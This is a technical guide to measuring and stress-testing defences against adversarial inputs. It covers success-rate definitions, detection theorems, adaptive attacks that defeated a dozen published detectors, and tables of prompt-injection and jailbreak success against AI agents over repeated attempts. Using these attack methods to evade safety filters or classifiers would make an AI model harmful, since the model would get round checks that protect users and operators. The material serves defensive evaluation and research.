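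Collecting new training data is often impractical. One collection of 10,015 skin images took 20 years to assemble. Neo therefore trains each version of the model on the original data plus a different set of computer-generated images unrelated to the task. For instance, if the model sorts animals and vehicles, one version might also learn to label certain made-up road signs "dog". The versions then classify ordinary inputs alike but behave differently on other inputs, and accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

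For each input, the filter takes the label y that the new model gives and computes

score = max over stolen versions j of [loss of the new model on y − loss of version j on y].

The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gives to y. Suppose an attacker has optimised an image until the stolen model gives the wrong label a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. If the new model gives that label a probability of only 30%, its loss is 1.20 and the score is 1.19. For an ordinary image, both models should give y about the same probability, so the score stays near zero.

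Without the filter, an average of 86.6% of the attacks prepared on stolen versions of the model also fooled the next version. Shan and colleagues found that, after one theft, the filter flagged at least 99.3% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 98.9% at 1%. For a service with a million inputs a day, the lower rate would avoid about 40,000 false alarms daily and barely reduce detection.

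An attacker who steals several versions of a model can prepare images that depend less on any one of them. Shan and colleagues considered a defence to have failed once more than 20% of attacks succeeded. By that standard, Neo withstood an average of 7.1 to 10.9 thefts at a false positive rate of 5%, depending on the attack and the images. Attackers who adapted to the system usually reduced this by less than one theft. The most effective adaptive attackers in the reported results practised on versions of the model they had built themselves, and reduced the average for CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4.

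The filter has to run every input through all the stolen versions, so processing time grows with each theft. For an ImageNet picture, it rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds after seven thefts. Neo also depends on the operator noticing each theft and keeping the training data somewhere the attacker can't reach. It does not cover attackers who search for adversarial examples by querying the new version directly, so the operator needs a separate defence against them.

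## Defining the success rate

A developer who reports that a filter blocks 90% of attacks may be counting only the inputs it flagged, or also those it repaired. The figure also depends on whether the developer divides by all attack inputs or only by those that would have fooled the unprotected model.

### Repaired, flagged or let through

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, define three rates, each a share of the adversarial examples in a test:

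- the prevention success rate is the share that the defence repairs, so that the model classifies them correctly;
- the detection success rate is the share that the defence fails to repair but flags;
- the defence success rate is the sum of the two.

The detection success rate, unlike the true positive rate, excludes flagged inputs that the defence also repaired. Wei and colleagues count the repair as the success and the flag as a kind of false positive, because it casts doubt on a correct answer.

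The defence success rate counts repairing an input and flagging it as equally good. An operator whose system must act on every input, as a car must at a stop sign, should look mainly at the prevention success rate.

### Five percentages from one test

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attack inputs to a filtered system. Without the filter, the model would have handled 100 of them correctly. The filter flags 20 of those 100. Of the other 900, it repairs 450, flags 360 and lets 90 through.

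| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, out of all attack inputs | 380 / 1,000 | 38% |
| Flags, out of working attacks | 360 / 900 | 40% |
| Flags, out of working attacks that the filter did not repair | 360 / 450 | 80% |
| Repairs and flags, out of working attacks | 810 / 900 | 90% |
| Harmless inputs, out of all attack inputs | 910 / 1,000 | 91% |

The 90% is the defence success rate for working attacks, and it is the best single measure of what the filter adds. The 80% measures the detector as a second line of defence behind the repair step. An operator who wants to know how often an attempt leaves a trace needs the 38%. The 91% counts attacks that would have failed without the filter as successes, so the same measure would be 10% with no filter.

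A tester can shift two of these figures without changing the filter. Suppose the test also includes 9,000 weak attacks that never fool the model, and the filter flags a fifth of them, as before. The share of harmless inputs rises from 91% to 99.1%, while the share of flagged inputs falls from 38% to 21.8%. The three rates that count only working attacks stay the same.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of feature squeezing with MagNet shows the same effect. Counting all adversarial images, instead of only those that fooled the model, lowered feature squeezing's detection rate on MNIST from 78.75% to 69.08%. On CIFAR-10, where fewer attacks failed, the rate fell only from 61.88% to 60.87%.

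Some of the "attacks" in a test of a language model may be requests that the model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities. Unprotected models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any jailbreak. When a test treats permitted requests as attacks, it counts a filter's false alarms as successes and its correct decisions to let requests through as failures.

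### A published rate of 83.5%

Wei and colleagues tested their defences on MobileNet, using the first 100 ImageNet validation images that it classified correctly. They made adversarial versions of these images with ten attacks, six of them variants of Carlini and Wagner's method. One of the defences classifies three altered copies of each image: one smoothed with a 3 × 3 median filter and two rotated in opposite directions, by 9 and 6 degrees. It then combines the answers or flags the image.

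The table shows results for four of the ten attacks. For the single transformations, the figures are the share of adversarial images classified correctly. For the combination, they also include flagged images.

| Defence | One-step attack | Repeated attack | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | Carlini and Wagner, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 5% | 5% | 47% | 10% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 22% | 28% | 74% | 84% |
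| Non-local smoothing | 11% | 26% | 68% | 20% |
| Rotation by 12 degrees | 41% | 55% | 73% | 68% |
| Combination of three | 53% | 64% | 89% | 87% |

No single transformation worked well against all the attacks. The combination had an average defence success rate of 83.5% (72.7% repaired and 10.8% flagged). It also flagged 3% of benign images. A 6-degree rotation alone repaired about 70% on average, so most of the combination's advantage over the best single transformation seems to come from flagging.

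The 83.5% figure is uncertain. It equals the mean of eight values in the paper, one of which appears to be the defence's 75% accuracy on benign images. The results for the ten attacks average 82.8%, and a later passage gives 79.7%.

A bigger problem is that all ten attacks were static and aimed only at MobileNet. Wei and colleagues gave the same images to four ordinary classifiers with no defence, which classified 80% to 90% of them correctly on average. Replacing MobileNet with the best of the four would therefore have scored higher than the transformations did. The test shows mainly that perturbations made for one model often fail when something in the system changes.

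Wei and colleagues also show how much accepting more false alarms can raise a success rate. They compared their defence with a consistency check like feature squeezing. With a low threshold of 0.5, the check flagged 96.6% of adversarial images on average, but also 59% of benign ones.

### Averages and the worst case

A success rate averaged over attacks is the rate for an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker can try all ten methods on the same image and needs only one to work. The one-step attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 images against Wei and colleagues' combination, so the defence withstood all ten attacks on at most 53 of them.

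The true number of images that withstand every attack could be much lower. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the images. If they succeed on the same half, the other half is safe from both, but if they succeed on opposite halves, no image is safe. The average success rate is 50% in both cases. Wei and colleagues' figures for separate attacks are even consistent with every image falling to at least one of the ten. To find the true number, a tester has to record which attacks succeed on each image.

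Average detection rates also depend on which attacks the tester includes. If each of the four underlying attack methods counted equally in the ImageNet test of feature squeezing, its detection rate would fall from about 86% to about 71%.

### Robust accuracy with detection

Robust accuracy with detection applies the worst-case rule to a system that may reject inputs. Let f(x) be the system's output for an image x with the correct label y, where the output is either a label or "reject". For a budget ε and a distance D, the measure is the probability, over test images, that

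f(x) = y, and f(x′) is y or "reject" for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines the complement of this rate, the share of images for which at least one of the two conditions fails.

Under the first condition, rejecting a clean image counts as an error. Without it, a system that rejects every image would score 100%, because no adversarial example would get through. The system may reject an altered version of an image, but it must label the original correctly.

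Many papers report only error rates. Tramèr derives a lower bound from them:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error),

where the false negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses and the clean error is the model's error rate on unaltered inputs. For a CIFAR-10 detector from 2021, these were at most 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives at least 56%. The bound is cautious, since it may count the same image twice. But it is valid only if the false negative rate holds for the worst attack within the budget, and a rate measured on a few fixed attacks may be far too low.

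Tramèr also found a way to check whether such a figure is plausible. He proved that a system with a given robust accuracy with detection at budget ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is at least as robust at ε/2. For an altered image x′, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on x′ and uses the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's label.

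The search always succeeds when the original system is robust on the image, because the clean image lies within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is within ε of the clean one, so its label must also be correct. The proof therefore relies on counting rejected clean images as errors.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the result lets readers compare detectors with ordinary robust classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% with detection at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best one Tramèr knew of reached 30%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known. The claims could still be true, since unlimited computing might make better classifiers possible, but he thought weak testing was a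 more likely explanation. Later attacks had already broken several of the detectors.

### Why the area under the ROC curve cannot replace it

Many detector papers summarise performance in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

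Two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly at the threshold an operator would use. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every benign input and the other 10% like ordinary benign inputs. Detector B scores all attacks like the highest-scoring 10% of benign inputs and cannot distinguish them from those inputs. Both have an AUC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of attacks and B catches 10%. When attacks are rare, only thresholds with very few false alarms are usable, but most of the AUC comes from other thresholds.

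The AUC also leaves out the model's own mistakes on clean inputs, and it is computed on a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure robustness to the worst perturbation of each image. Tramèr could not derive a useful bound on robust accuracy from an AUC alone and left out defences whose papers gave only that figure. Feature squeezing had an AUC of 94.24% on ImageNet, but it missed 14% of successful attacks and flagged 8.33% of benign images. Xu and colleagues had also excluded failed attacks from the AUC.

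### Attempts and attackers

A filter that blocks 99% of attempts does not stop 99% of attackers, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and passes 50% at the 69th.

Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates for a single attempt with success rates over many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another on the same model. The first method could collect 392 answers to each request, and it succeeded if the answer picked by a scoring model was harmful. The second had a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. They also sent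 160 plain requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore gives two jailbreak methods the same limit of five candidate answers before comparing them.

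Real attempts are rarely both independent and equally likely to succeed. A fixed filter treats identical images the same way, so resending one gains nothing. Some targets are also harder than others. If half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but only 43% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, and an operator who closes accounts after a few flags can end the attempts early.

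Several reports from 2025 and 2026 give success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts. They measure the whole system, including the model's own resistance. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), repeated five attacks 25 times each on an agent using an older Claude model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents against an attacker who could revise the injected text up to 64 times. The last column of the table shows the rate the formula predicts from the first attempt.

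| Model | Source | First attempt | Within k attempts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 80% (k = 25) | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% (k = 10) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% (k = 100) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 2.0% (k = 15) | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.66% (k = 64) | 73% |
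| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.23% (k = 64) | 27% |

The tests differ too much to compare results between sources. In most rows, repeated attempts succeeded less often than predicted, probably because nearly every attempt failed on some tasks. GPT-5.5 is the exception. The original injections worked on it only a quarter as often as on Sonnet 5, but once the attacker could revise them, they worked more than twice as often as on Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared only first attempts would therefore have chosen the model more vulnerable to revised injections.

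The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when they aimed to change the agent's answer, but only 7.90% of the time when they aimed to make the agent change something in an application. The setting can have an even larger effect. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks succeeded by the 200th attempt without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

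Another way to report persistence is to count the attempts an attacker needs. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in prompt injection by email, successful teams averaged 89 submissions before first getting past a text classifier and 506 before first getting past a language model acting as judge. These averages understate the effort because they leave out teams that never succeeded, but a few very persistent teams can also raise them considerably.

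*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives full credit for a success on the first query and less credit the more steps a success took. The score is convenient for ranking attacks, but an operator can't tell from it whether many attacks succeed slowly or a few succeed at once. Success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts distinguish these cases.

### Errors in judging success

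For text, the measured rate also includes the judge's mistakes. If a share α of attacks truly succeeds, the expected measured rate is

T × α + F × (1 − α),

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if T and F are 90% and 30% for the first, and 76% and 16% for the second.

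The judge's errors matter most for strong defences. If only 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks but also counts 2% of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

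### What a claim should state

A bare percentage can't be checked or compared. A claim about a filter's success should state:

- how many attack inputs the tester used, how the tester chose them, and how many worked without the filter;
- how many of the working attacks the filter repaired, flagged and let through;
- the false positive rate at the same threshold, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs with and without the filter;
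- the perturbation budget and distance, or for text the limits on length, computing and attempts;
- what the attacker knew, and whether the attack was static or adaptive;
- the result for each attack, and the share of inputs that withstood all of them;
- robust accuracy with detection, where the test has a fixed budget and correct labels;
- the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and whether the attacker could revise the input in between;
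- how the tester decided that an attack had succeeded, with the judge's error rates;
- the margin of error, which for a rate of 53% on 100 images is about 10 percentage points either way;
- for a live system, how common attacks are and what share the filter stops before anyone acts on the output.

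## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

An attack that a developer calls adaptive can still be too weak to test the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that hardly any developers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. The team re-tested thirteen defences that three leading conferences had accepted, and circumvented all of them. The table shows twelve of these, and its figures are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ℓ∞ unless it says otherwise.

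| Defence | What it does | Earlier result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Fourier Transform | Compresses the input | over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 changed pixels (median) fool it |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | Mixes the input with random images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| The Odds are Odd | Flags inputs whose scores shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks flagged | 0% flagged |
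| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | Checks the input with one detector per class | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
| Temporal Dependency | Compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | some attacks failed at any distortion | every attack succeeded |
| Generative Classifiers | Classifies and flags with generative models | above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
| k-Winners Take All | Makes the model's gradients useless | 50.0% | 0.16% |
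| Rethinking Cross Entropy | Trains the model with a different loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combines models trained on different tasks | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Combines models trained to differ | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Combines models of different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |

Some of the remaining accuracy has little to do with the defence. The model used in Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without the mixing, so the mixing added almost nothing. A version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, although the same kind of network scores more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

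Tramèr and colleagues used existing attack techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs a different one. The steps below follow their work and the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

### State the threat model

The tester starts by writing down the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Without this threat model, nobody can refute the claim, because it doesn't say what it covers. For a filter in front of a picture-moderation model, it might read as follows:

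- the attacker wants a banned picture to be labelled harmless without raising a flag;
- he may change each colour value by up to 8 steps;
- he knows the transformation, the detector and the threshold, but not the random draws for a particular upload;
- he has no fixed limit on computing time.

The last point matters because, as Carlini and colleagues note, few realistic attackers can compute 100 attack steps but not 1,000.

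The tester then has to stay within these terms. If a developer claims robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, an attack that uses a different distance may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim.

### Attack the whole pipeline

The attack should account for every component that processes an input, including the detector. The paper proposing the Sparse Fourier Transform defence computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone and showed that compression repaired them. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in their attack, which needed no approximation because every step was differentiable. Their attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels per digit, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

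Defences with random components need particular care in testing. The original evaluation of ME-Net approximated the gradient of the reconstruction step, but computed each gradient from a single random draw. It also restarted the attack several times, which helps little when every step follows a noisy gradient. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws at each step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference averaged the finished perturbations from several attacks, but if each attack has failed, their average will probably fail too. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the mixing step.

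To check that such an attack works, the tester can fix the random draws at one value. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and measure how much protection it adds.

### Match the attack's objective to the defence

An attack searches for an image that maximises a number called the objective. If the objective can rise without bringing the attack closer to success, the attack may waste computation on raising it.

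One version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training has a detector for each class. It outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if even that score is too low. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class 3. If a perturbation raises both by 2, the objective improves from 3 to 5, but the system still gives the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class t at a time and maximised

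score of t − highest score among the other classes

until t was in the lead, and only then raised the score of t further to avoid rejection. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best image. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37% at a false positive rate of 5%.

The Odds are Odd compares the model's class scores on an input with its scores on noisy copies. An ordinary gradient attack pushes the model to be unusually confident in the wrong class, while an attack that looks for the smallest change stops so close to the decision boundary that noise tips the image back. The detector notices both. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a benign image x_t from another class and minimised

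‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the list of class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The altered image then gets nearly the same scores as an ordinary member of the wrong class. The detector flagged 17% of these images. A stronger setting of the defence, which uses ten kinds of noise and thousands of model runs per input, flagged only 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the detector's own false positive rate.

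*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the thirteenth defence, is a detector that flags an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if a gradient attack takes too many steps to change the label. Borderline images tend to fail the first check, and confidently misclassified ones tend to fail the second. The developers attacked it with a four-part objective, which is hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confidently misclassified image and moved it in a straight line back towards the original. They often found an image along that line that passed both checks.

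### Run the attack until it stops improving

The Ensemble Diversity paper ran its gradient attacks for ten steps. The table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' result | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps from three random starts | 7% |
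| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from stopping the attack too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate no longer rises. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defence took a million. Carlini and colleagues also recommend starting the attack from at least ten random points.

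Repeated attempts against a random filter, such as DiffPure, can succeed by luck. The Generative Classifiers defence misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. The tester should therefore run each finished adversarial image through the defence many times with fresh random draws, and report both how often the attack succeeds and the chance of at least one success in several attempts.

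### Add query and transfer attacks

Query attacks don't need a gradient, so they are useful for testing even if real attackers would never get enough queries. If a query attack succeeds where a gradient attack fails, something is wrong with the gradient attack. In k-Winners Take All, a tiny change to the input can make the model's loss jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope at each step by averaging results from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

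The developers had relied on transfer attacks, which they described as the strongest attack without access to the model. But according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so surviving them is no evidence for a claim of 50% accuracy.

The source model, on which the tester prepares a transfer attack, also matters. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, prepared nine attacks on 18 models and ran them against 163 others. On CIFAR-10, the hardened models misclassified 12.28% of clean images. One attack prepared on ordinary models raised this to 15.68%, but the same attack prepared on a hardened model raised it to 29.47%. The robustness of the hardened source model made no clear difference. Earlier benchmarks had used only ordinary source models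 and so underestimated the threat to hardened targets.

Query attacks do badly against randomised defences, so a filter may survive them because of its noise. Carlini and colleagues also advise trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. This attack is crude, but it doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't block it by hiding them.

### Report the worst case for each input

The tester now has results from several attacks and should combine them image by image. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the system withstands attack a on image x, by giving the correct label or rejecting the altered image, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is

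average over images x of [minimum over attacks a of s(a, x)].

An image counts towards the worst-case figure only if it withstands every attack and the system also classifies the clean version correctly. This figure is often close to the lowest average for any single attack, but never higher. Reporting it also avoids comparisons in which one filter is better against one attack and another filter is better against a different attack.

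A tester can never be sure that no better attack exists, but some results make one less likely. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after lowering accuracy to 11% and 37% for the two versions of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. The design was simple, with no obvious mechanism for hiding gradients, and running the attack for 200 steps from ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

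### Signs of a weak test

Readers can often spot a weak test from the published figures. One trace of obfuscated gradients, accuracy that stays above zero when the budget is unlimited, appears in the results for Error Correcting Codes. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. The code took exponentials and logarithms in a sequence that made the gradients numerically unstable. Other signs are:

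- **The claimed budget would change what a person sees.** The Sparse Fourier Transform defence claimed over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels, but 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit.
- **The adaptive attack does hardly better than the static one.** This was true of an adversarially trained model behind Mixup Inference.
- **Two similar attacks give very different results.** Against *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, one version of a gradient attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and another over 32%. The developers had written their own attack code, which left out a standard step that keeps the size of each change constant.
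- **The attacks are nearly identical.** Three versions of the repeated gradient attack amount to little more than one attack.

A test can avoid all of these mistakes and still miss an attack that works. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench cover

AutoAttack runs its four attacks with fixed settings, so results for different models are comparable. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy against AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budgets, and its ImageNet test uses 5,000 images.

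These tools suit an ordinary classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image. To keep its ranking reliable, RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Many pre-processing defences have at least one of these features. Rounding and JPEG compression give zero gradients, random resizing and diffusion purification draw new random numbers for each image, and Defense-GAN searches for the closest image its generator can make. The tools don't suit detectors either, because AutoAttack tries to change the label without testing whether the system would then reject the image.

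A developer can still run AutoAttack on such a defence, but only a poor score is informative. In Lee and Kim's tests, for example, DiffPure did much better against AutoAttack than against a repeated gradient attack suited to the purifier.

### Keeping the defence secret

An operator might object that real attackers rarely know the filter. Fenaux and colleagues similarly argue that transfer attacks are the most realistic threat to models, because companies guard their weights and rate limits make query attacks difficult. They then asked how much an operator loses by revealing whether a model has been hardened. The table shows the error rates for one attack on ImageNet.

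| Attack prepared on | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attack works best when the attacker's choice matches the operator's. If the operator announces a hardened model, the attacker prepares on a hardened model too, and the error rate is 36.41%. An operator who keeps the choice secret can mix the two. With an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, both of the attacker's options lead to the same error rate:

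0.2153 × 58.16% + 0.7847 × 30.01% = 0.2153 × 34.84% + 0.7847 × 36.41% = 36.07%.

Secrecy therefore gains the operator 0.34 percentage points here, but requires running an unprotected model about a fifth of the time. Across the nine attacks and two image collections, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can harm security, but an effect this small is a weak argument for hiding a defence's existence.

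The study doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from knowing a filter's design, and that gain can be large. Several transformations that stopped most static attacks failed completely once the attacker took them into account. Nearly all of the protection from such a filter depends on keeping its design secret, and attackers may discover it. Sitawarin and co-workers needed only a few hundred queries to identify a pre-processing step from a system's answers.

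Attackers can also succeed without learning the secret. Zhang and colleagues fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models without knowing their weights or architecture. They used a technique from 2016, an ordinary gradient attack on several public image models at once. They also point out that an attacker can test images through a private account before using one in public.

An operator can reasonably keep the threshold and the detector's weights private, since this makes an attack take more work. But the test should give the attacker both. Otherwise it measures how well the operator keeps secrets as well as how well the filter works, and the result no longer applies after a leak.

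### Handing the test to an AI agent

Adaptive tests take expert time, and few researchers do them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one paper re-tested earlier defences. An AI agent that could read a paper, study the code and write a working attack would greatly reduce the expert time these tests need.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how close agents were to breaking published defences. They searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years, and found 211 sufficiently different image defences with public code. They couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it relied on outdated software. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 that a teacher had rewritten for an online course to make them easy to analyse.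 The agent receives the paper and the code and has to produce adversarial images. Scoring is automatic because a program can check whether the defended model misclassifies them.

An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. Giving the model a published attack on the same defence did not improve its success rate much, so finding an idea for the attack was apparently not the main obstacle.

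These results are from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so 21% is a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the published attacks. A developer can already use an agent as a cheap extra attacker. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the images, but the developer learns little from a failed one, because the agent may have failed for reasons unrelated to the filter.

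### A plausibility check for detectors

Readers who can't run an attack can use Tramèr's theorem to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. The theorem turns a system f that may reject inputs into a classifier g that never does. If f labels an input, g gives the same label. If f rejects it, g gives the label f assigns to an accepted image within ε/2 of the input, or a random label if there is none.

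Suppose f has an error rate of α on clean images, counting rejections as errors, and a robust accuracy with detection of 1 − β at budget ε. Then g has an error rate of at most α on clean images and a robust accuracy of at least 1 − β at budget ε/2.

Suppose a picture has a single pixel with a clean value of 100, and ε is 8. The system f labels values from 97 to 103 correctly and rejects everything else from 92 to 108. An attacker with half the budget, 4, changes the value to 104, which f rejects. The classifier g then searches from 100 to 108, finds that f accepts 103, and returns the correct label. It cannot find an accepted value with a wrong label, because the search range lies within 8 of the clean value, where f accepts only values it labels correctly.

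The general proof rests on the triangle inequality. If x is the clean image, x′ the altered one and x″ the image whose label g uses, then

D(x, x″) ≤ D(x, x′) + D(x′, x″) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Therefore, if g gives a wrong label, f gives the same wrong label to some image within ε of x. If g finds no accepted image, f must have rejected x itself, which counts as an error. Either way f fails on x too, so g fails on no more images at ε/2 than f does at ε. On clean images, g gives the same label as f whenever f gives one, so g's error rate cannot be higher than f's.

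The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector for budget ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. But this detector may reject every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. That classifier would give a detector with at least 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the detector might reject or misclassify up to 21% of clean images.

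### Applying the check

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr usually relied on the lower bound calculated from the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the clean error. Added together, these rates cover the three ways a system can fail on a test image: it flags the clean image, lets an altered version through with a wrong label, or misclassifies the clean image.

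This bound gave at least 56% for the CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and co-workers, at an ℓ2 budget of 4. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2 should exist, but the best that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

The table compares this claim with nine others, including Miller and co-workers' claim of 75%. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the classifier he used for comparison, at half the detector's budget.

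| Detector | Images | Detector's budget ε | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | ℓ2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
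| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Generative Classifiers | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Jha | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

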